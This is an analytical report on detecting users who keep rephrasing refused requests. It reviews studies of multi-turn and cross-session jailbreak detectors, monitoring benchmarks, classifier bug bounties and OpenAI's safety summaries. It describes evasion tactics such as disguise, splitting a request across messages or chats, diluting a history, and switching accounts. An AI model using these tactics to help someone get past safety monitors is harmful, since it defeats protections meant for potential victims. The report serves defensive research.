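The repeated-pressure comparison tests whether repeated refusals make the model more likely to keep refusing (inertia) or more likely to answer. Suppose the model answers less often after one refusal than after one harmless exchange. With 20 refusals, that gap should widen if inertia builds up, and shrink or reverse if pressure makes the model more likely to answer. The harmless exchange on a different topic is a control that, as Jordan points out, the door-in-the-face experiment lacked. Without it, a tester can't distinguish the effect of a refusal from the effect of changing the subject.

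Counting the direct request in an empty conversation, the table needs seven histories and two wordings, which makes 14 conditions. Testing 100 requests in each condition, with ten replies to each request, takes 14,000 conversations. In Jordan's data on Opus 5, adding requests narrowed the margin of error more than adding replies to the same requests, so any extra budget should go to more requests.

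The tester should insert real refusals, collected beforehand from the same model, rather than rely on the model to refuse during the test. Every request should appear both with and without a refusal before it. This keeps blatant requests from being overrepresented in the refusal condition and avoids the partial answers that complicated Opus 5's result. In the main test, the refusal should come immediately before the new request, because Simhi and colleagues found that the most recent reply had the most influence. A follow-up test could place the refusal earlier in the conversation.

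The rewordings also need to be written in advance, because if software writes them in response to each refusal, wording and history change together. People should check that each rewording still asks for the same content, since Jordan's 265 rewritten requests show how much changes when the content differs. The judges should see only the final request and reply.

Requests that a model always refuses when asked directly can reveal wearing down but not inertia, because an earlier refusal can't lower a success rate that is already zero. To detect inertia, the tester needs requests that the model sometimes answers, or enough replies to measure a very low success rate.

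Inserting refusals usually requires a developer interface, where the tester controls the conversation history. Consumer chatbots add memory, classifiers and hidden instructions, so the tester should repeat the main comparisons in the real product with its normal reasoning setting, which can greatly affect the results. Two of the models Yang and colleagues tested sometimes gave way on logic and maths problems with reasoning switched off, but never with it at maximum.

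Half of the requests should be harmless ones that resemble the dangerous ones, such as a carer's question about a parent who has taken the evening pills twice. If one refusal makes the next more likely, that may stop a poisoner who asks again, but it also makes a mistaken refusal harder for the carer to correct.

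## Track intent within one conversation

A model's reaction to its own earlier refusals varies by model and topic, so a service can't rely on those refusals to make the model keep refusing someone who keeps asking. The service can run a separate safeguard alongside the model. A safeguard that checks the whole conversation should catch more than one that checks each message alone when a user disguises a goal or splits it across messages, but the extra history also contains more harmless text that the safeguard can mistake for harmful.

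### What a fair comparison needs

A tester comparing the two kinds of safeguard has to run both on the same conversations. The harmless conversations matter as much as the attacks, because ordinary users also role-play, argue and ask about alarming subjects. If the harmless conversations are all polite chats about topics like cooking, any safeguard will look accurate.

Both safeguards also need the same false-positive rate, because a safeguard can catch every attack by flagging everything. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, replayed 896 conversations to two detectors. One caught every attack only because it flagged every conversation, including the harmless ones.

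The false-positive rate has to be measured per conversation, because a per-message safeguard makes a new decision at every message and its mistakes add up. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless ten-message conversations.

Qiu and Li's second detector had this problem. Given each message alone, it flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of attacks. Given everything the user had written so far, it flagged 22% and missed 4.2%. History reduced both kinds of error, so including it was better under any reasonable weighting of the two. But Qiu and Li had tuned the detector on complete prompts, which resemble a full history more than a single message, and this may explain part of the gain. All the attacks were disguised with word-substitution codes. A chatbot that flagged 22% of harmless conversations would also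 be unusable.

Testers should change their approach when a safeguard blocks them. Replaying old conversations can't measure how well a safeguard withstands this, because nobody in those conversations was trying to get past the safeguard being tested.

A safeguard should get credit for a flag only if it comes after the conversation shows evidence of harmful intent and before the model gives the dangerous answer. A flag on the opening greeting has no evidence behind it, even if the conversation later turns harmful, and a flag after the answer is too late to prevent the harm.

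### The harm window

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi turned this rule into a measurement in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026). Their benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. Some transcripts contain a decomposition attack by the user, and others contain a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads.

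Each harmful transcript has a *harm window*. It opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and it closes when the agent carries out the attacker's final goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one example, with messages numbered 0 to 71, a user gets an agent to steal a company's financial data:

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
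|---|---|---|
| 1 | Begins a harmless search | Too early |
| 14 | Drafts a deceptive email | Too early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email (window opens) | Credited |
| 67 | Commits to sending out the stolen data | Credited |
| 68 | Sends the data (window closes) | Credited |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

This window is unusually long, at 44 messages. The median is ten for decomposition and two for prompt injection.

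Pramod and colleagues gave the model Gemma 4 different views of each transcript and compared the results at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. For decomposition, they were:

| What the monitor judges | Attacks flagged at any point | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 33% |
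| The whole task, with full history | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The agent's latest action, with full history | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Suspicious quotes picked from the full history | 93% | 50% | 38% |

The middle columns use whichever threshold gives the best result, which a real service couldn't know beforehand. The last column uses a threshold set on separate harmless transcripts, and the false-positive rates there were between 8 and 13%.

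Tracking the whole conversation clearly worked better than reading a single message when any flag counted. But when only well-timed flags earned credit and the threshold was fixed in advance, the single-message monitor outperformed two of the three monitors that read the history. Nearly all the lost credit was due to flags raised too early.

But many of those early flags were reasonable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, two fell on steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis. The monitor that judged the whole task also tended to flag the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Counting only flags on the agent's messages raised its best score from 17% to 41%. Catching a deceptive email before the agent sends it might still be useful to a service, so the low scores partly reflect a strict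 definition. The definition is also hard to apply. When two AI models labelled 40 of the transcripts, they agreed on which message opened the window in 27.

The rule needs to change before it can cover someone who keeps asking a chatbot after it refuses. In the benchmark, only the agent can open the window, so any flag in a conversation where the model refuses counts as a false alarm. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts but ended each copy with a refusal at the point where the window would have opened. With most models, even monitors told to judge only the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48% of these copies.

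When a user keeps rephrasing a refused request, the refused attempts are the evidence of intent. For a chatbot, the window in which a flag counts could open at the first request whose aim is clear from the conversation so far, and close just before the first reply that contains the forbidden content. If the chatbot refuses four plainly worded attempts and answers the fifth, a flag on any of the five requests would count. Conversations in which every attempt fails need a separate score, because a flag there prevents nothing but isn't a mistake either. The conversation with the carer who asks again about the evening pills should be classed as harmless.

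### Read each reply with its context

Anthropic's older filters against weapons requests checked the prompt and the reply separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers could get past them by scattering pieces of a request through a longer text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the request.

Attackers who disguise a request get less accurate answers. On a set of hard science questions, two methods of disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%. Plain rewording should reduce accuracy little or not at all, because the model still answers an ordinary question in ordinary words.

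The replacement, called an exchange classifier, works in three steps:

1. It checks the user's prompt before the model starts to reply.
2. While the model writes, it checks the reply a few tokens at a time, each time together with the conversation that led to it.
3. If its score passes a threshold, the service stops the reply.

The third step fits the timing rule because the service can cut off a reply partway through if it becomes dangerous.

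### Escalate only what looks suspicious

Reading context takes a lot of computation because a monitor may have to read the same text many times. If a conversation has 20 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation so far at each message reads 210 messages' worth of text instead of 20. Storing earlier computations reduces this work, and so does sending only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

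In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage version, a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one, which decides what to refuse. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because the small classifier never refuses a request itself. But it must miss few attacks, since the larger classifier never receives the ones it misses. If the first stage passes on 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches about 86%.

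This version cost less than a fifth as much as the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, which alone cut the larger classifier's cost to about a third. The two-stage design roughly halved the remaining cost.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that calculates a score from numbers inside the chatbot's model. The model already computes those numbers to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. This works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

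Training the probe raised the same timing problem as the harm window. Two exchanges may begin identically and only one may become harmful, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues gave almost no weight to passages that the probe scored as harmless, so it could learn to keep its score low until evidence of harm appeared. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training so that one alarming word wouldn't trigger a flag.

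### Two vulnerabilities against thirteen

Anthropic paid testers to attack each version, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Most studies of detectors lack adaptive testers like these. A vulnerability counted as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Real traffic flagged |
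|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the old filters, but the difference could easily be chance. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so if the two systems were equally strong, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had about a 25% chance of being found in it. A result at least this favourable to the new classifier, with two or fewer of the 15 found there, would then occur by chance about one time in four.

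Pooling the exchange classifier with the two-stage version gives 7 vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries and lowers the probability to about 0.08. Adding the final system lowers it to about 0.045. These calculations treat every query as an independent chance to find a weakness. If one tester's discovery led to several related reports, luck becomes a more plausible explanation. Testers would have to find more than 50 vulnerabilities in total for an 80% chance of confirming a true halving of the rate.

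The conditions also differed. The old filters protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the final one protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters much more than the model it protects. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, paid less for attacks that worked on few questions, and gave testers sample questions with marking criteria. The samples probably made the testers' work easier, but the new rewards changed what they aimed for, so it's unclear which system these changes favoured.

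The evidence still favours reading context. Three systems that do so had lower rates than the one that didn't, and they flagged less real traffic. No paid tester found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Experts outside the bounty programme did find methods that worked broadly against the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

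Anthropic's first classifiers refused 0.38% of traffic, while the final system flagged 0.05%. Context explains little of that fall, because the separate filters in this comparison already flagged only 0.073%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure also includes correct flags. The system recorded these flags during a month of real traffic without blocking anything.

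These tests mainly concern disguise. They also leave out the outcome most relevant to repeated rephrasing, because one dangerous answer obtained on the twentieth try would not count as a serious vulnerability.

### Encode the turns separately, then relate them

A detector can also handle long conversations by summarising each turn before comparing them. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, built one that works as follows:

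1. A small language model reads each turn separately, up to 256 tokens, and turns it into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A second small model takes these lists in order, with a label for who was speaking, and looks for patterns across turns, such as a return to a topic the chatbot refused earlier. It can also look back at individual words.
3. The second model gives a probability that the conversation is an attack, and the detector flags anything above 50%.

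This saves a lot of computation. With 24 full turns, comparing every token with every other takes about 38 million comparisons per layer, while comparing tokens only within their own turn takes about 1.6 million. The second model adds relatively few.

In June 2026, Hu and colleagues reported results on 14,038 conversations, 42% of them attacks. The detector caught 92.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. The best competitor, Claude Opus 4.7, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.9394, compared with 0.8691 for Opus. F1 would be lower in real traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

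The researchers all work for Zscaler, a security vendor with a commercial interest in such detectors. The comparison also favours their model because they trained it on 98,626 conversations that included the same kinds of attack as the test set and drew on some of the same collections of harmless chats, while Opus is a general-purpose model. They removed duplicates between the training and test sets, but about 55% of the test attacks were synthetic, and a detector can learn the style of synthetic text as well as the signs of an attack.

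Hu and colleagues also tested a version that kept the first step but averaged the turns instead of relating them to one another. It caught only 75.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of harmless conversations. Both versions had the same turns and training data, so the full detector's gain came from how the second model used them.

The test does not reward early detection. The detector classifies the whole conversation except the last reply, so a flag at the end counts as a success even if the chatbot gave a harmful answer halfway through. The detector also reads only the latest 24 turns, so a refusal drops out of its input after 12 more exchanges.

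Much of the test covers gradual escalation, along with role-play, disguise and sudden harmful requests in otherwise harmless chats. The training data included 4,657 conversations in which a user reworded a refused request until the model complied. But no source of such conversations is listed for the test set, so the headline result is weak evidence about repeated rephrasing.

### When more history hides the signal

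*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, September 2026) tested an existing detector called GradSafe on longer conversations. GradSafe pairs the user's text with a short word of agreement and calculates a *gradient*, which describes how the model's internal settings would have to change to make that agreement more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a text by how closely its gradient matches a stored example.

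The researchers scored user messages one at a time or in groups, and used the highest score as the score for the whole conversation. They used 537 attacks written by people. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

With groups of three messages, the detector's AUC was 0.98 against 183 synthetic harmless chats, but 0.76 against 2,000 real ones from WildChat. The threshold chosen on the synthetic chats wrongly flagged 9% of them and 91% of the real ones. The real chats were messier and longer than the synthetic ones, which were polished and mostly two turns long. The extra length gave the detector more chances to produce one high score.

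On the real chats, adding history made the detector worse. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B:

| User messages scored together | AUC | Attacks caught at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 51% |
| Two | 0.79 | 42% |
| Three | 0.76 | 40% |
| All | 0.74 | 32% |

Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, meaning that the harmless messages around a dangerous one pull the combined gradient away from the stored example. On another model they tested, Qwen2.5 7B, the detector was close to useless with either the full history or single messages. The AUC order reversed there, with 0.59 for the full history and 0.56 for single messages. At a 10% false-positive rate, though, the detector still caught more attacks with single messages (15%) than with the full history (10%).

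The detector failed against gradual escalation even on Llama. On 149 successful automated attacks of this kind, its AUC was 0.50 using single messages and 0.32 using the full history, meaning that with the full history the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary chats. The users' messages stayed neutral, and the harmful material appeared in the chatbot's replies, which the detector doesn't check. This is a good reason to check replies as well, as the exchange classifier does.

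The studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. Conversation history helps detection when the evidence is spread over several messages and the detector can connect them, as with coded or divided requests. It can hurt detection when one message contains most of the evidence and the detector blends that message with the rest of the conversation.

### What applies to repeated rephrasing

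None of these tests measures how well a safeguard handles someone who keeps rewording a refused request. None meets all four conditions of a fair comparison either:

| Study | Main attacks tested | Same conversations | Equal false-positive rates | Adaptive testers | Credit for timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Disguise | No | Roughly | Yes | Partly |
| Pramod and colleagues | Decomposition, prompt injection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
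| Qiu and Li | Disguise | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Escalation, role-play, disguise | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sheta and colleagues | Mixed tactics, escalation | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The closest result comes from Sheta and colleagues' 146 conversations of direct requests. Scoring messages one at a time gave an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.73 when they were scored in groups of seven. This suggests conversation history adds little when the user asks directly, but the study doesn't separate out requests repeated after a refusal. The studies also don't report separate results for self-harm, where earlier signs of distress can change the meaning of an ordinary question.

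In repeated rephrasing, unlike escalation or disguise, every attempt contains the whole request. A safeguard could therefore judge each message alone and keep a count of similar requests it has already blocked, so it may not need to reread the whole conversation.

If a filter blocks 90% of rewordings, independently of one another, a user who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it. If the service ends the conversation after the third blocked attempt, the chance falls to 27%, even though the filter is no more accurate on any single message. The benefit would be smaller if the user learned from each block. The service would also end the conversation of a carer whose question the filter wrongly blocked three times.

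A tester could compare three safeguards on the same conversations: a per-message filter, the same filter with a count of blocked attempts, and a classifier that reads the full history. The attackers should be people or software that reword their request after each refusal, and the harmless conversations should include people who reword a question after a mistaken refusal. If all three safeguards are set to the same false-positive rate per conversation, the tester can see whether a simple count is enough or the service needs the more expensive classifier. The tester should also record how often attackers open a new chat, because that resets the count and prevents the classifier from reading the earlier messages.

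## Connect attempts made in separate conversations

When a user opens a new chat, the model's input usually contains none of the earlier requests or refusals, so refusal inertia can't help the service, and a count of blocked attempts restarts at zero. In the earlier example, with a filter that blocks 90% of rewordings and a limit of three blocked attempts per conversation, the user had a 27% chance of success. Over seven conversations, the user gets 21 attempts and an 89% chance.

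To link those attempts, the service has to keep something from each conversation and check it in later ones. The main options are:

| Remedy | What the service stores | When it checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match similar requests | A numerical summary of each earlier request | At every new request | Misses very different wordings, and links harmless requests that look alike |
| Retrieve requests that share a goal and classify them together | The text of earlier requests | At every new request | Retrieves requests that had a different goal |
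| Carry a short note forward | A few facts about earlier warning signs | When a later chat raises a serious concern | The note is missing, wrong or out of date |

Rephrased versions of one request should be easier to link than the parts of a request that has been split up, because the versions all ask for the same content, while the parts may share neither words nor topic.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this difference in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They tested the Llama Guard filter on single messages that came either from dangerous biology questions or from questions that models normally answer. Its AUC was 0.71 for reworded whole questions and 0.60 for fragments, which is not much better than guessing. Training the filter on examples of these attacks raised the figures to 0.89 and 0.76. Fragments were therefore harder to recognise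 as harmful, which isn't quite the same as being harder to link to one another.

Even so, most research on separate conversations tests fragments, partly because they can succeed where asking for the whole fails. Brown and colleagues found that fragments worked far better than any method of asking for the whole on GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question. On four of the other six models, however, at least one method of asking for the whole worked as well as fragments or better.

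### Match a new request to similar ones

Matching comes from work on attacks on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker who sees only the labels can send many slightly altered copies of a picture until one gets the wrong label. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that turns each picture into a list of numbers, stores the lists for a while, and raises an alarm when a new picture is too close to its nearest stored neighbours. They also described "query blinding", a general strategy against such detectors. According to *Blacklight* (2020), the detector took a lot of computation and reset itself after every alarm, so it caught few of an attack's queries and a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that a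 detector that waits for k similar neighbours can raise at most one alarm per k + 1 queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that harmless queries are sometimes unexpectedly similar, and that attackers can adjust the size of their changes to stay below the alarm threshold.

A chat service has less time to detect repeated rewording than an image classifier has to detect repeated queries, because a reworded request may succeed on the third try. But the service can also identify the requests it refused. If it stores only those and compares them only with later requests from the same account, it avoids flagging most of the ordinary rewording that follows an answer.

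The matching doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose the service stops a user after three blocked attempts that it recognises as versions of the same request, even if each one came from a new chat. The first block starts the count, and the filter still blocks 90% of rewordings:

| Share of later blocked versions the service recognises | User's chance of success |
|---|---|
| All | 27% |
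| 80% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% |
| None | 88% within 20 attempts |

A service that recognises only half of the repeats still cuts the user's chance of success by more than half, because each new attempt gives it another opportunity to find a match. The calculation assumes that the user doesn't learn from each block. A user who moves further from the original wording each time would be harder to match and might also get past the filter sooner.

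Matching requests against stored ones is better for counting failed attempts than for catching the one that succeeds, because a wording unusual enough to get past the filter is probably also unlike the stored versions.

Comparing requests across all users would also link strangers who happen to ask similar things, as in some of the pairs that Kireyev compared. Limiting the comparison to one account avoids most of these false links, but it would still correctly match requests from harmless users, such as the carer who opens a new chat to ask again about the evening pills after the service wrongly refused to answer.

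### Retrieve requests that share a goal

Similar wording isn't enough to link fragments. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in three separate chats. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, designed a system to recognise that such questions belong together:

1. A small model turns the new request into a list of numbers. Liao and colleagues trained it to give similar numbers to parts of the same task, even when their topics differ.
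2. The system finds the stored requests with the most similar numbers.
3. A larger model reads the new request together with the ones retrieved, works out what task they would serve, and labels it harmful or harmless.

The test used 334 tasks that the small model hadn't seen in training, half of them harmful. The tasks came from an existing dataset that had already split them into 2,005 requests. For each request, the ten closest matches in the store included on average 77% of the other parts of the same task. The figure fell to 65% after software reworded the requests once. The drop shows that wording still affects the matches, even though the system was trained to disregard it. But the test doesn't measure how well the system would link two versions of one request, because the parts it had to connect were different questions from the start.

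With five retrieved requests and the reworded test set, the results depended heavily on the model that gave the verdict:

| Model giving the verdict | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 9.0% |

Retrieving more requests helped. Llama caught 50% of harmful requests when given one retrieved request and 76% when given five. Liao and colleagues didn't test the same models with no retrieved requests, so the full benefit of looking at other conversations is unknown.

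These false-positive rates would be too high for a chat service. They apply to single requests, and tasks in the test averaged six requests each. If Llama's errors were independent, it would flag at least one request in 43% of harmless tasks. Even its 9% rate per request is far above the rates of Anthropic's filters on real traffic.

The detection rates are also optimistic because, when the system judged a request, the store already held all the other parts of the task, including ones that a real user wouldn't have sent yet. In practice, the system would find no related requests for the first part and only one for the second.

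The size of the store affected matching less than its contents did. When Liao and colleagues added the test requests to 50,000 real ones from WildChat, the closest match belonged to the right task 96% of the time. When they added five look-alikes for each request, similar in meaning but with a different goal, the figure fell to 77%. With the look-alikes and 24 competing tasks in the store, the five retrieval models they compared ranked the right task first for 51 to 62% of harmful requests, compared with 88 to 96% of harmless ones.

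A store of real users' requests would contain many that look alike but have different purposes. Poisoners, carers, nurses and novelists can all ask about the same medicine. Liao and colleagues' test store pooled requests from every task instead of keeping a separate history for each user. A shared store could connect attempts made from several accounts, but it could also make strangers' unrelated questions look like parts of one plan. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated requests could get harmless users blocked, and they present the method as a tool for monitoring and triage.

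### Keep each user's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues keep a separate store of messages for each user to avoid combining different users' requests. Their monitor scores every message and keeps the user's 30 most suspicious, however old they are. At each new request, a model reads those 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful. If it flags the user, the service refuses all further requests. This improves on the monitor they first considered, which reads only a user's latest messages. An attacker can defeat that version by sending enough harmless messages to push the harmful ones out of view.

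The tested histories contained 10 to 400 messages. For fragments, reading the stored messages together raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard. A larger model seems better at identifying what the messages have in common.

The AUC figures make the method look more usable than it is. When Brown and colleagues set the detector to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13 to 19% of its flags were correct. That share didn't fall steadily as they diluted the harmful messages from one in ten to one in 4,000, but it fell from 16% to almost zero for a detector that judged messages one at a time. Keeping the most suspicious messages therefore protects against dilution. The paper labels one column the false-positive rate, but the column gives the share of flags that were wrong, so the share of harmless users who would be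 flagged is unknown.

This design should work better on repeated rephrasing than on fragments. Each plainly worded version of a refused request would get a high score, and after a few attempts the store would contain several requests for the same thing. Brown and colleagues also ran the detector on reworded whole requests, but the figures above are all for fragments.

### Record what the user has obtained

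Magnet, a system from August 2026, keeps one checklist per user instead of storing messages (Isak and Dressman, 2026). Experts first broke each kind of attack into the components it needs. A model reads only the chatbot's side of each conversation and ticks the components that the user obtained. Ticks from all of the user's conversations stay on the list. Magnet flags the user when the ticks cover a set share of the components for any kind of attack.

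Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that judges each conversation alone and one that reads the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's conversations:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct | Harmless histories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 1.8% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 3.6% |

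The paper doesn't give the false-positive rates in the last column, but its other figures exactly fit a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, with 3, 7 and 6 false alarms. If that was the test, looking across conversations caught at least 46 more attacks and raised three or four more false alarms. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the 20-message detector, a difference that could be chance.

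Magnet would be a poor choice for detecting repeated rephrasing. A refusal gives the user nothing, so it adds no tick to the list, which could still be empty after 50 refusals. The first tick would come only when an attempt succeeds, after the user has the answer and the harm window has closed. The test of Magnet also counted some failed attacks as harmless histories.

Magnet also ignores duplicates, so attackers can't hide by flooding their history with copies. Isak and Dressman repeated the messages of one conversation up to 25 times. The 20-message detector's detection rate fell from 59% to 43% because copies filled its limited space, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%. When someone keeps rewording a request, however, the repeats are the evidence, so a service would have to count them separately.

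In the same study, Isak and Dressman measured how much attackers gain from spreading a goal across conversations. They split each of two goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, into parts and tested nine models. They sent all the parts in one message, in successive messages of one conversation, or in separate conversations, and counted a run as a success if it earned at least half the points on a checklist. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% for one message, 26% for successive messages and 37.4% for separate conversations.

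Unlike the average across models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful advantage from spreading the parts across separate conversations. The same appears true of GPT-5.6 Sol, which never earned half the checklist points for either goal, however the requests were sent. Isak and Dressman suggest that models balance capability and safety differently. Twenty runs for each combination of model, goal and way of asking are too few to rank the models, but the results show that a service should test its own model before assuming that separate conversations are its weak point.

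### Carry a short note forward

ChatGPT already uses *safety summaries*, short factual notes on earlier conversations that OpenAI described in May 2026. They are meant for cases where a request looks harmless on its own but an earlier chat contained warning signs. With a summary, the model can recognise the danger, withhold harmful details and direct the person towards support.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and they aren't meant for personalisation or long-term memory. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context may be relevant, and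 how long the model should take it into account.

OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations, and reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These were internal tests, and OpenAI published no baselines, so readers can't tell from the figures how often ChatGPT still fails. It's also unclear whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If ChatGPT had given the safe response in half of the self-harm tests that spanned several conversations, a relative gain of 39% would raise that to about 70%, while a gain of 39 points would raise it to 89%.

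Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, ChatGPT's starting rate was at most 72% if the 39% gain was relative, or at most 61% if the gain was 39 percentage points. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing at least 28% of these tests. OpenAI designed the tests to be hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be different.

The summaries can't have caused all of the improvement. They carry information between chats, so the gains within one long conversation presumably come from training ChatGPT to take more account of earlier context, which OpenAI did at the same time. Both the training and the summaries may have contributed to the gains across conversations. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to test the newly trained model with and without summaries on the same high-risk cases.

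OpenAI also assessed the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. OpenAI doesn't say who or what gave the scores, and the factuality average could hide serious errors. An average of 4.33 could mean that two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. An error in a summary can affect every relevant chat until the summary expires. For example, if a summary recorded a novelist's plot as the novelist's own plan, ChatGPT might respond too cautiously to that person's ordinary questions.

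When someone asks again in a new chat, a note can include their reason for asking, which a count of refusals can't. "Said last night that they wanted to die" and "is caring for a parent who took a double dose" call for different replies to the same question about medicine. But the reason may be false, and a note that preserves a cover story would help a poisoner.

OpenAI says the summaries cover signs of distress or harmful intent, but doesn't say whether a refused request alone is enough to create one. Someone who asks a plain question, gets a refusal and closes the chat might leave no summary. A simple test is to have simulated users ask for the same content in five separate chats, with and without other warning signs, and check which chats produce a summary and whether later replies change.

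### Work out which conversations belong to one person

A service that tracks individual users has to link each user's conversations, usually by account. Magnet and the detector from Brown and colleagues are both built on the assumption that each attacker keeps one identity. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to set up each account, perhaps with new payment or verification details, and the switching may itself look unusual. They cite a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved.

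Those costs would add up over a long campaign, but someone who wants a single answer may need only one more free account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device, login token or IP address, and leave the testing to future work. Linking by IP address would wrongly group people who share a connection. If the study chatbot did this, one student's refused requests for the answer key could count against everyone on the school's network.

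People who use a chatbot without logging in are even harder to follow. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* mentions cookies that help keep a visitor's preferences across sessions without a login. A cookie could also link refused requests, but only until the visitor deletes it or switches browsers. To compensate, a service could apply stricter safeguards to each message from logged-out visitors, but it would then mistakenly refuse more people who have done nothing suspicious.

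A service may still keep chats that don't appear in the user's history. OpenAI, for example, can keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety reasons. Such limits affect how far back a service can link attempts. If it deletes messages after 30 days, it can't link them to an attempt made five weeks later, unless it keeps a brief record, such as a count or a note, for longer.

Business customers often want none of their data stored, and the two largest developers have responded differently. Anthropic requires customers who use its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days. It expected the rule to be unpopular but called it essential against attacks "that span multiple requests", according to Axios (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

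OpenAI is trying to detect patterns of misuse without letting its staff read the messages. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, meant for risks that include repeated probing of safeguards and coordination across accounts. The messages stay on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of what they find. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. The announcement contains no detection or false-positive rates.

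The system is for businesses and developers, so it doesn't change how OpenAI stores chats from free and personal paid ChatGPT plans. Users on those plans include most of the people this kind of tracking would need to protect, such as a teenager in crisis who keeps opening new chats.

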